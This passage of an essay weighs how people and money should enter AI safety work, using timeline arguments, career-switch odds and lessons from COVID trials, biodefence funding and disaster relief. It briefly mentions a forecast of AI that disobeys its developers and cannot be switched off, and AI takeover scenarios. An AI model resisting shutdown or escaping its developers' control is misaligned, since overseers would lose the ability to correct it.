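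*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also argues that extra effort does more good in advocacy. Part of its evidence is that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society groups did, but this does not show what one more meeting would change. In a February 2026 survey, AI safety leaders also ranked advocacy, policy and governance highest. An area that leaders agree is neglected may not stay neglected for long, because other people hear the same advice.

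Election spending may already be an example. Public First's $63 million was about half of all outside funding for AI safety in 2024. But money for campaign advertisements doesn't pay people to draft bills, so one kind of political work can have plenty of money while another has too little. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, billionaires fund most of the obvious things, but candidates and some partisan groups cannot accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. A few hundred dollars may therefore be harder for them to replace than for a research group with a rich backer.

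### What a month's delay costs

Rodriguez cites a calculation by Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on scenarios with little time left. Suppose work can still help for 12 months and changing careers takes three of them, leaving nine useful months. Waiting one month reduces that to eight, a loss of a ninth, or 11%. Waiting a second month loses an eighth of what is left.

More generally, a delay of d months removes a fraction d/(T − s) of the useful time, where T is the useful period and s is the time needed to switch, both in months. The result depends heavily on T. A month's delay removes 3% of the useful time if T is three years and less than 1% if T is ten years. If T and s are both one year, the useful period ends before the move can achieve anything.

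The same calculation shows when delay is worthwhile. In Zabel's example, spending a month finding a better role is worth it if this raises the value of the remaining eight months by more than 12.5%. The difference in value between crowded and neglected work can easily be larger than that. Rodriguez asks listeners to make a plan within a week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. This is sensible for people who already know what suits them, but others may do better to spend some of that time comparing options.

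Some opportunities disappear all at once. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, says he thinks the chance of timely, strong regulation was lost in 2025, when industry lobbying weakened California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Dickens is less worried about weak first laws, because legislators can strengthen them later. A short review of past cases gave him the impression that weak regulation leads to strong regulation more often than not. If he is right, missing the best moment for a law does less harm than Brundage fears, provided there is enough time to pass a second one.

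### Should people plan for short timelines?

Timelines are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed humans at most important work. Many people argue that effort counts most if that happens soon, because fewer people will be working on the problem and the danger will be greater. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor questioned this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026). They distinguished a scenario's likelihood from its leverage, meaning how much a given effort would achieve if the scenario came true. They compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

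For work against an AI takeover, Taylor and MacAskill multiplied the reduction in risk by the value of the future if no takeover happens. A rushed transition could still go badly in other ways, such as a handful of people seizing power. Taylor scored the future without a takeover at 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill at 0.044 and 0.068. The 2035 score is about 1.3 times the 2027 score for Taylor and 1.5 times for MacAskill, so their ratios are closer than their scores. If both dates are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Both scored 2045 lower than 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

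MacAskill and Taylor thought it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who could start immediately would clear that bar. They doubted that funders would, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly, and money can grow in the meantime. But growth alone is a weak reason for an individual donor to wait. At the 10–25% a year they gave for the effective altruism community, resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. If a donor's fund and the rest of the field grow equally fast, k/R falls as quickly as the fund rises, and the donor gains nothing by waiting unless k has risen too.

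MacAskill and Taylor acknowledged that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put short timelines first. They mainly wanted people to accept that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterwards.

In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney, who had commented on a draft of that paper, leaned slightly the other way, towards planning for AI to arrive soon. He argued that fewer people will have time to help if it does, that the near future is easier to predict, and that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse. He also saw good reasons to plan for later dates, especially for young people who will have more influence in ten years and for work that can't be rushed, such as building a movement.

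Delaney argues that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall should work on the worlds where AI arrives unusually early, because most of the danger they see may lie there. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely may see most of the hope in worlds where AI arrives late, and so may have less reason to hurry.

Delaney tentatively suggested planning for the date by which one thinks advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving. The two sides agree more about individuals than their titles suggest. Experienced people who can start now should concentrate on the near term, while Delaney would have school pupils plan for later dates even if both groups make the same forecast.

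Events since January have changed the probabilities more than the leverage. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) thought in November that superintelligence might arrive around early 2028 without measures to slow AI down. He complained that most non-technical people in AI safety were not doing work likely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about the date, that is a serious failing, but a field that moved entirely to such work would be badly placed if he were wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that many people were revising their timelines that month, but that many were sceptical.

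### A checklist before committing time or money

1. Estimate how many people and how much money already go to the specific kind of work, such as drafting state laws. The total for AI safety is too broad.
2. Ask whether recent attention has made that work more productive or only more popular.
3. Find out who would do the job, or pay for the project, otherwise. Employers and charities can often answer this if asked directly.
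4. Subtract the value of the work or giving that would have to stop.
5. Check whether something else is the real bottleneck, such as managers, or whether the result depends on a close vote.
6. Write down the useful period and the time needed to switch, then work out what a month's delay costs.
7. Consider whether the plan would still make sense if 2027 passed quietly.

A reader who thinks the risk is small can use the same list with a smaller k. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% should value cutting it by a given proportion a hundredth as much as someone who puts it at 10%. This rules out leaving a useful career or making a large donation purely to reduce AI risk, but leaves steps that take little money or effort or have other benefits, such as protecting valuable AI systems from theft, reporting AI failures at work, or asking a supplier for the results of outside tests.

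Sceptics with relevant expertise could also check the evidence for the alarming claims. They may be harder to replace in that work than they expect, because most people who choose a career in AI safety already believe the danger is large.

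## What sudden attention and money did to other fields

Other fields before AI safety have received more help than they were ready for. American microbiologists were offered huge sums for research on biological weapons after 2001. The budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of US medical research, doubled in five years. Doctors launched hundreds of drug trials in the first months of COVID-19. After almost every large disaster, strangers send lorryloads of clothes. Researchers have since measured some of the results, and much of the effort was wasted in ways that people entering AI safety could repeat.

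### Hundreds of trials, few answers

By 9 April 2020, about 100 days into the pandemic, scientists had planned or started 689 trials of ways to treat or prevent COVID-19, according to *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. The median trial aimed to enrol 120 people, and 110 of the trials tested the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine.

About three-quarters of these trials assigned people to treatments at random, which is the right way to find out whether a drug works, but most were far too small. According to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, if 10% of patients die without the drug, a trial needs 2,005 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall in deaths. If 30% die, it needs 540. The median planned size of a treatment group in the randomised trials was 134.

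Estimates of how many COVID-19 trials could answer their research question depend on the criteria used. Janet Woodcock, who directed the US government's work on COVID-19 drugs, estimated that 5% of more than 400 trials were randomised and large enough, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2021). *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* (Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues, 2022) examined 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020. It counted a trial as informative if the trial did not repeat an earlier one, followed the US regulator's advice on design and recruited patients roughly as planned. Of the 194 trials that could be judged on all three criteria, 29.9% met them all.

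That figure could be too low, because a trial failed the assessment if doctors or patients knew who was getting the drug. Britain's very successful RECOVERY trial would have failed on those grounds. The figure could also be too high, because a trial could pass by recruiting as many people as it had planned to, even if that was too few.

Only 4.1% of the trials were exact repeats by Hutchinson's strict definition, but 82% tested the same treatment on the same kind of patient, at the same stage of research, as a trial that had started earlier. Repeating a trial can be useful because it helps check whether the first result was a fluke, but running many small trials also produces flukes. If all 110 hydroxychloroquine trials had finished and the drug did nothing, the chance of at least one wrongly finding a benefit at the usual threshold would have been about 94%.

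The small trials also left fewer patients for larger ones. Officials and researchers at a workshop that the US Food and Drug Administration requested concluded that by the time larger, better trials were ready, patients and hospital staff were often no longer available (Reagan-Udall Foundation, *COVID-19 Lessons Learned*, 2022).

RECOVERY avoided this by being one big trial that almost any British hospital could join. It compared several treatments with the same group of patients receiving usual care, required very little paperwork from hospital staff, and measured a clear outcome, whether the patient was alive after 28 days. Britain's chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol patients in it and a few other national trials. By mid-June 2020 it had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and that hydroxychloroquine did not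 help.

The design alone does not explain RECOVERY's success. BioCentury's *Mastering master protocols* looked at 16 trials that tested treatments under a shared set of rules, and judged only RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP to have delivered. RECOVERY had a national health service behind it, and one of its leaders, Peter Horby, had been on daily calls with doctors in Wuhan since 2 January, according to REF 2021, a British government assessment of university research.

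The equivalent in AI safety would be dozens of new groups testing the same method on different models with different measures, so that nobody could combine the results. They would use up computing time and access to frontier models. A newcomer can avoid most of this by joining a large existing project or copying its measures exactly.

### Old work under a new name

In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the National Institutes of Health, had $42 million for biodefence research that year and $1.6 billion by 2004.

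In March 2005, 758 microbiologists complained in an open letter in *Science* that biodefence money was diverting research from more common diseases such as tuberculosis. The signatories cited a 41% fall since 2001 in grants for studying standard laboratory microbes unrelated to biodefence, according to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2005). Another 77 scientists employed by the NIH itself soon joined the criticism (Miller, *NIH scientists criticize agency*).

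NIAID replied within two weeks, in its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), that the new money had come on top of its other funds, which had grown by more than half since 2000. It also criticised the microbiologists' count for comparing five years with a period eight months shorter, and for covering only four of the review panels that handled such grants, when there were 21 in 2000 and 30 by 2004. Correcting for the shorter period alone reduces the 41% fall to about 32%, so that mistake explains little of the fall, but the missing panels could explain much more.

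NIAID's own figures for research project grants give each side something:

| | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence grants | 95 | 491 | 887 |
| Other grants | 3,242 | 3,478 | 3,280 |
| Money for other grants | $1,324 million | $1,483 million | $1,622 million |

Research outside biodefence did not shrink overall, but 792 of the 830 grants that NIAID added between 2001 and 2005 were for biodefence. Basic research on ordinary bacteria could have shrunk even though the non-biodefence total hardly changed. NIAID's claim that the new money diverted nothing is too strong, because its director had taken $233 million from existing grants to secure an anthrax vaccine.

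Some of the growth in biodefence came from reclassifying existing research. Before 2003 NIAID paid for studies of anthrax and plague out of its general microbiology budget, and it then moved many of them to the biodefence budget. As NIAID pointed out, this freed money for research on other microbes. Biodefence funds also paid for work on tuberculosis and salmonella. The harm was that outsiders could no longer tell how much extra research the country had bought. Searching grant summaries didn't help much, because the word "plague" also appeared in summaries of grants that didn't study the plague bacterium.

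One safeguard was that the NIH's ordinary panels judged biodefence applications alongside others when scientists had proposed the projects themselves. In 2004 the success rates were close, at 25.9% for biodefence and 23.5% for the rest, so the label alone did not win a grant. But NIAID used separate panels for projects it had invited.

An AI company could relabel work in the same way by moving the team that makes its chatbot more reliable into a "safety" department. A university could do it by adding a paragraph about AI risk to a project it had already planned. Neither is dishonest if the work helps, but relabelling makes a field look better staffed than it is, which may put off people the field still needs.

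### Helpers who need someone to look after them

Disaster researchers have studied unrequested help since the 1950s. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, New York received five lorryloads of pumpkins. Holguín-Veras and Van Wassenhove (2014), in *Strategies to Manage Material Convergence to Disaster Sites*, estimate that only 5–10% of the goods arriving at a disaster are urgently needed. Another 30–35% may be useful later, and 60% should not have been sent. These are rough estimates, but people interviewed after Japan's 2011 earthquake gave similar ones.

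Useless goods do the most damage by taking up workers' time. At one Japanese distribution centre, a third of the staff were handling clothing. *Policy Analysis of Material Convergence Challenges* reproduced the problem in a computer model. Without controls, the workers in the model ended up concentrated on goods nobody needed while urgent supplies waited.

Volunteers can have the same effect. In the two and a half weeks after the 2001 attacks, the American Red Cross received about 22,000 offers of help and processed 15,570 volunteers, according to Lowe and Fothergill's *A Need to Help*. They conducted in-depth interviews with 20 people who had volunteered on impulse and three Red Cross professionals. One woman joined a medical team waiting for injured survivors, saw perhaps five people come in, and stood there "with nothing to do". A Korean speaker lied to get past the gate because she was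 sure that bereaved families needed a translator.

The interviews are too few and too dependent on personal contacts to show how common either experience was. But they suggest that the same disorganisation can leave some people with nothing to do once they join, and keep out others whose skills are needed.

In a survey of 24 relief groups, 19 had had volunteers turn up unasked, and most of those groups found them useful, according to Newswise's *Untrained volunteers may do harm as well as good during disasters*. However, 42% reported injuries to volunteers, and there were two deaths. After the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, an estimated 2 million people helped, many of them in search and rescue, long before outsiders could have arrived in such numbers.

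Relief workers have found that specific requests help. Holguin-Veras, Perez and colleagues learned from 22 interviews that, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, local officials used news reports to tell the country what they needed (*Emergency Logistics Issues Affecting the Response to Katrina*). In an experiment in *When Helping Hurts*, news reports about the benefits of giving cash significantly raised the share of donors who gave cash instead of goods.

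Few people in AI safety can judge whether a research idea is good. If 5,000 newcomers each took half an hour from one of the field's 100 most experienced researchers, those researchers would lose an average of 25 hours each, more than half a working week. Newcomers can reduce this burden by reading what an organisation has published, then sending a specific question or a short piece of work. Organisations can help by publishing what they do and don't need.

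### After the money stops growing

Between 1998 and 2003 the annual NIH budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, or 76% after inflation. It then grew by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and not at all in the next two years. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, used NIH records to see what happened to scientists applying for its main research grant.

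| Applications for new projects | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Grants awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Success rate at the first attempt | 18.7% | 17.0% | 7.9% |

The NIH awarded slightly more of these grants in 2006 than before the doubling took hold, and each was worth far more. But laboratories had hired young researchers during the boom, and there were many more applications. Scientists also applied more often as their odds of winning a grant worsened, which left them less time for research and gave their colleagues more proposals to review.

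This can happen to a field even if nobody cuts anything. Freeman and Van Reenen describe the number of researchers with a simple formula:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

Here K(t) is the number working in year t, I(t) is the number of recruits, and δ is the share who leave each year. A field with 1,000 researchers, of whom 5% leave annually, needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To grow to 2,000 in equal steps over five years, it must recruit 250 people in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that it needs only 100 a year, so openings fall by about two-thirds just as the largest group of trainees is looking for work.

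They argue for growing slowly because they assume that disruption rises faster than the number of people hired. If it rises with the square of the number hired each year, hiring 100 people in one year causes 100², or 10,000, units of disruption. Hiring 20 a year for five years causes 5 × 20², or 2,000. The square is only a convenient assumption, but anyone who has tried to train several new colleagues at once will recognise the problem.

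The effect of the doubling is harder to judge. The number of biomedical publications from American laboratories kept growing steadily after 1999, with no obvious jump. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that the science may have improved in quality rather than quantity, and that nobody knows what would have happened without the money.

One proposal is for universities to put part of each grant into a reserve to support researchers when budgets level off, but it came with little evidence on how well this would work. Biodefence offers a more practical example. Its budget stopped growing after 2004 but stayed at about $1.6 billion to $1.7 billion because Congress kept renewing it. Researchers who had moved into the field were therefore less exposed to a fall in funding than they would have been with a one-off grant.

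The danger in AI safety is that many people will be hired on one-year contracts, paid for by a few donors whose fortunes depend on the share prices of AI companies. If those prices fell or the donors lost interest, the newest hires would probably lose their jobs first, and some would have left good careers for those jobs.

### Fast money that its recipients liked

Fast Grants was a private fund for COVID-19 research, started in 2020 by the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the scientist Patrick Hsu. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, it offered scientists $10,000 to $500,000 for work that could help within six months, and promised a decision within 48 hours. The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 in a week. During 2020 they raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants (RealKM, 2021).

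The founders later surveyed the recipients. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 32% thought the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. One grant went to the Yale team behind SalivaDirect, a successful saliva test that the university's public health school had not funded in time.

These answers are weak evidence, because the funder was questioning its own grantees, who had reason to be grateful and perhaps to hope for more money. Scientists also cannot easily know what would have happened without a grant. Asking the rejected applicants would have been more informative, since some may have found money elsewhere and done the work anyway.

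Economists have a better method, which is to compare people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed one. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this for NIH grants between 1980 and 2000, in a study cited by Freeman and Van Reenen, and found that winning had only a small effect on how much a scientist published. This is a good reason to distrust the 64%, but it does not show that Fast Grants failed, because the NIH grants were ordinary grants in ordinary years.

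The fund's eligibility rules are more instructive than its survey. Only scientists who led their own research and were already working on COVID-19 could apply, so reviewers did not have to judge whether a complete beginner could do the job. If an AI safety fund copied the 48-hour turnaround but not that restriction, its reviewers would have a much harder task.

### Warning signs

All four kinds of waste are easier to stop early, before people have signed contracts and announced results.

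| Kind of waste | Warning sign in AI safety | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated small projects | Several new groups announce similar experiments, and none explains how large an effect it could detect | Ask each group which existing project is closest and why it didn't join |
| Relabelled work | A safety budget jumps while the staff and projects stay the same | Compare this year's list of projects with last year's |
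| Experts' time lost to newcomers | Senior researchers publish less as their organisations grow, and applicants wait months for a reply | Count the hours they spend on interviews, advice and supervision |
| Collapse after a boom | Many short contracts begin at once, paid for by the same few donors | Ask who will pay the salaries in the thirteenth month |

None of these signs is proof. For example, a senior researcher may publish less because training others is now the best use of their time, and two similar experiments may be the right way to check a doubtful result.

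### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference between AI safety and these other fields may be how much time is available. The NIH could have doubled its budget over ten years, as its supporters in Congress first proposed, and there would still have been cancer to study. If AI safety work can only help for another year, people hired after that would come too late. In the hiring example above, the gradual plan would have 20 new people in place in that year and the fast plan 100. A collapse in funding two years later would be hard on those 100 people, but it would not undo their work.

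A short deadline makes the other kinds of waste worse, however. On the same assumption, hiring 100 people instead of 20 causes 25 times as much disruption in the first year, and experienced staff have to absorb all of it in the only year that counts. A badly designed experiment also leaves no time to run a better one. Coordination can be quick. RECOVERY produced its dexamethasone result about three months after enrolling its first patient, but it could use hospitals and research staff that were already in place, and AI safety has much less existing infrastructure.

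Medicine also had an agreed test of success, the share of patients who died within 28 days. AI safety has no equivalent, and researchers disagree about which methods would work on systems more capable than today's. Putting most of the field into one large project could therefore be a mistake that 20 small ones would have avoided. The lesson from RECOVERY applies best where people already agree on the question, such as whether a particular safeguard stops a model from helping to make a weapon.

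Disaster relief is also a poor guide, because officials on the ground usually know within days that they need water or translators, whereas AI safety organisations may not know what they are missing. An outsider with an unfamiliar skill could therefore be more valuable to them than their current vacancies suggest.

People who think the alarm about AI is overstated may find biodefence the closest comparison. Some critics thought the whole programme was an overreaction to a handful of anthrax letters. No large biological attack on the United States followed, but that does not show whether the money was wasted, because it was spent to prevent or prepare for such an attack. Spending on AI safety could lead to the same dispute.

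Researchers also tend to study rushes that went wrong. The American programme that struggled to organise drug trials was part of Operation Warp Speed, which also helped companies develop COVID-19 vaccines in under a year by combining stages of testing they normally do one after another. The money came suddenly and on a far larger scale than anything in AI safety, but the companies already knew how to make and test vaccines, and the government had agreed to buy the doses.

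## Moving into full-time work on AI risk

People who move into AI safety give up other work and may spend months applying before they learn whether anyone will hire them. In 2023, 80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than half of its readers should work on AI risk, because other problems were "similarly important" and people do more good in jobs that suit them. By 30 November 2026, the advice was much more insistent. Rodriguez told listeners that she used to answer "Yeah, maybe" when people asked her whether to switch, and that she would no longer hedge.

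### Whether to move at all

Rodriguez was speaking to a narrower audience of scared people who already think superintelligence may be only a year or two away. She believes that within 12 to 18 months companies could have AI that is smarter than humans in every way, doesn't do what the companies want and can't be switched off. Someone who finds this unlikely has much less reason to hurry.

She also asked people to leave other good causes, such as preventing malaria and ending factory farming, and said they could return if the world got through the danger. Some people in those causes had already objected in 2025, when 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on advanced AI. They feared the decision would sideline useful work because of one forecast. 80,000 Hours admitted that it was "taking a bet" that might not succeed. A commenter called untanglerfish suggested that it promise to return to its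 broader focus if, for example, AI models failed to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030.

The chance to return later doesn't fully answer the objection, because a child who dies of malaria in 2027 gains nothing from a charity worker's return in 2028. The usual reply is that AI risk threatens far more people. Suppose a charity manager saves 20 lives a year that nobody else would save. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of human extinction by one in 400 million would save as many lives on average. Almost any guess about AI risk makes that reduction look easy to achieve, which is a good reason to distrust the calculation. Nobody can measure whether one more person working on AI risk lowers it by that much, has no effect or slightly raises it, whereas the manager has fairly good evidence about the 20 lives.

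Nobody has to settle this before applying. Applying takes a few hours, and the hard choice comes only with an offer. By then the applicant knows what the job is and can ask the employer who would do it otherwise. In *My Mid-Career Transition into Biosecurity*, jefftk, who used to earn money to give away, advises others in that position to apply and ask whether the organisation would rather have their time or their donations.

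### Which kind of work

Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving thinks most people should be doing one of three things, according to Rodriguez:

- influencing AI companies, either as employees or as outside advocates;
- influencing policy that can move very fast;
- doing safety research that can pay off quickly.

Jobs inside AI companies have problems of their own, but people can do all three kinds of work elsewhere. METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute test how risky AI models are. Encode and the Secure AI Project push for strong state laws. Nightingale and the Midas Project tell the public what the companies are doing.

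Zabel's job is to plan for AI arriving soon, so she leaves slow work off her list. In 2023, 80,000 Hours suggested a PhD in machine learning. That takes years and would be useless on Rodriguez's timetable, but it could still suit a 21-year-old who expects to have a decade. People who are unsure when AI will arrive can look for skills that are useful either way. Someone who learns to test AI models in 2027 will probably still find work doing it in 2032.

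Jobs that fewer people want are also worth considering. Some recruiters report getting dozens of qualified applicants for a research post but no more than five for other posts, even when hundreds apply. Coefficient Giving, a funder, said in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it had extended a deadline to 24 May because too few people had applied for jobs assessing grants. This was a job advertisement, so the funder had good reason to stress the shortage, but an extended deadline is better evidence than a general appeal.

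Experienced managers can also start an organisation. According to Astral Codex Ten, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September, which offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Founders don't need to be hired, but they have to recruit and supervise other people straight away, so this is a poor first job for someone who has done neither.

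### Testing fit and building evidence

Calum Best, who moved from global health to AI safety, was stuck for two years because the decision felt too big. Rodriguez passes on his advice to begin with one application, one conversation or one evening of reading. The next step should be to try a small piece of the actual work. Someone considering policy could spend a weekend writing a two-page memo on a bill before their legislature, then ask a person who works on such bills whether it would have been useful. An engineer could repeat a published safety test on a public model and see whether the result holds. People who dread a second weekend of this have learned, before changing careers, that the work may not suit them.

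The same work can later serve as evidence of skill. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes how Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, was repeatedly told to write in public about AI safety and doubted that this was a good use of most people's time. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared her doubts. He thought applicants should show that they had already done well at the kind of work they wanted, which for most jobs isn't writing. Luca, who works at 80,000 Hours, got his job partly because he had built his own platform for matching people with AI safety jobs, and someone who had seen it recommended him. His colleague Rodriguez chose this example, and nobody knows how many people built something similar and got no response.

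Courses are a good way to learn about the field, but collecting them does little for an application. MATS is a 12-week research fellowship whose mentors, from AI companies and nonprofits, rank the applicants they would like to take. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* examines which parts of the summer 2026 applications predicted those rankings. Given one applicant whom a mentor had ranked and one whom no mentor had, choosing the one who listed more kinds of AI safety activity would identify the ranked applicant 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

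Understanding the risks mattered more. MATS asked applicants to put several AI risks in order and scored how closely they matched a reference answer. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top-scoring fifth, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. But the question partly measures agreement with the reference answer, so a well-informed sceptic might score badly.

### What the odds are

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* has the best current figures for a training programme. Applicants for summer 2026 could choose several tracks, so the same person can be counted in more than one row.

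| Track | Applicants | Offers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Fellows in the winter 2027 MATS round will get $6,400 a month plus housing and meals. The first application takes a few hours, and some applicants then take a three-to-five-hour coding test. Applications closed on 6 September, the day before Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, so MATS figures don't yet include the people he alarmed, and the odds of getting in may be worse next round.

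Jobs can be much harder to get. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 study, draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. But the average applicant's chances are a poor guide to a strong applicant's. Another recruiter routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. If 20 such people compete for one job, each has a 5% chance on average, however many others apply.

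Beginners have few openings. Eight AI safety organisations, none of them frontier AI companies, were advertising 69 jobs on 17 June 2026, according to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026). Only 6% of those jobs, about four, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles.

If each application independently has a 3% chance of leading to an offer, the chance of getting no offer from n applications is 0.97ⁿ. It therefore takes 23 applications to have an even chance of at least one offer, or 92 hours at four hours each. Longer searches are normal on these odds, since about one person in five would still have no offer after 50 applications. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes its late-career author's own search, which involved 24 applications in 2024 and 27 in the first four months of 2025 on the way to a new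 job.

In practice, the outcomes of one person's applications aren't independent, because employers look for similar things. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews with twelve mentors and offers from five, in a round where most applicants got none. Suppose half of applicants have a 5.5% chance each time and the other half 0.5%. The average is still 3%, but only 42% of applicants would have an offer after 23 applications. Someone with 23 rejections would have a 77% chance of being in the weaker half, and their next application would have about a 1.7% chance of success. They should change the kind of job they apply for or the evidence they offer before applying again.

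A single rejection means little. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. This doesn't prove that reapplying helps, because people who had come close or improved were probably more likely to try again. But it does show that an earlier rejection doesn't rule an applicant out.

Selectors also struggle to predict from applications who will do well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application details explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. The cohorts were small, and they included only accepted applicants, so nobody knows how the rejected ones would have done.

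### What training programmes lead to

MATS reports that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. Many would probably have got there without MATS, since they had to be strong candidates to win a place. BlueDot Impact estimated that only about one in six of the graduates it found working in the field were there because of its course.

In a 2025 survey, MATS asked former fellows how the programme had helped them. Of 123 who replied, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Enthusiastic alumni were more likely to reply, but apart from skills, the benefits respondents named mainly help a person get hired. An applicant who can already do the work may therefore get similar benefits in less time from one short project for someone whose opinion employers trust.

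### Why employers say they can't find people

Rodriguez's complaint that organisations can't find the right people can be accurate even though one post drew 670 applications, because "the right people" here means people who need little guidance. Nick (2026) had raised the apparent conflict in February, months before her appeal, in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, arguing that jobs that attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials, don't look neglected.

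One reason is a shortage of senior researchers to supervise juniors. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that this shortage was limiting growth. It made employers extremely selective, and AI made matters worse by raising the standard a person had to meet to be useful. An organisation with two senior researchers who can each supervise three people has six junior places, however many people apply.

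Some evidence points against a simple shortage of supervisors. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS expected to take 80 fellows but heard from 87 prospective mentors who wanted 223 between them. So plenty of researchers were willing to supervise, at least for a few months. Organisations may instead lack supervisors whose judgement they trust, or the money and staff to support more of them.

Some employers would also rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person, according to some of the applicants interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*. A bad hire can do real harm in a small team. But an employer who expects to have only 12 months of useful work left, and spends six of them searching, gives up half of what a good hire could have done.

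Employers also find it hard to tell which applicants are good. AI now helps applicants tailor their CVs so closely to a vacancy that recruiters can't trust them, and some applicants couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs when a recruiter called. Able outsiders with honest CVs may still lack "context", meaning familiarity with the field, and *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* (gergo, 2025) attributes many early rejections to this. Three organisations in the 2026 interviews admitted they had trouble judging credentials from elsewhere.

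None of this establishes how large the shortage is. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gathered the available evidence in April 2026 and found only outdated or unreliable sources on many points. An appeal for more people is weak evidence that anyone will hire a beginner.

### The costs of a failed move and when to stop

Seven of the 18 professionals in those interviews felt they could no longer keep investing in the move. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs, and most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. The researchers found most interviewees through an earlier article about hiring problems, which may have attracted people with complaints, so the share who struggle could be lower in general.

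Unpaid work is a particular danger. Marais spent six months redesigning one AI safety website and part of another for free, with her paid work as a side project. By June she had promising leads but no confirmed contract, and she had heard other newcomers speak of exploitation. Voluntary work can be worthwhile if it produces something to show the next employer, but it favours people with savings, regardless of ability.

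Some precautions cost little:

1. Keep the present job until a written offer arrives, or ask for unpaid leave with a right to return.
2. Before the first application, set a limit on the hours and savings to spend.
3. Agree an end date for unpaid work, and permission to show the result to others.
4. Record the stage of each rejection. Repeated rejection on paper suggests the wrong jobs or unclear evidence, repeated failure in work tests suggests a missing skill, and repeated near misses are a reason to continue.
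5. After about 20 rejections without an interview, stop and change course.
6. Write down what would justify returning to the old field, such as a forecast that has clearly failed.

Grants can replace some lost income. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* praises BlueDot's career transition grants but notes that almost no entry routes are designed for mid-career people. Three of the professionals interviewed in 2026 had won such grants or paid fellowships. One person who completed the move called the grants opaque and hard to navigate from outside.

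Rodriguez acknowledges that a move might not work out. Her colleagues who advise career-changers find that many drop out once they see how much work it takes. She tells people that even if they fail, they will know they gave it their best shot. That is some consolation, but the limit on savings is more important for a parent with a mortgage.

### How employers can take in newcomers

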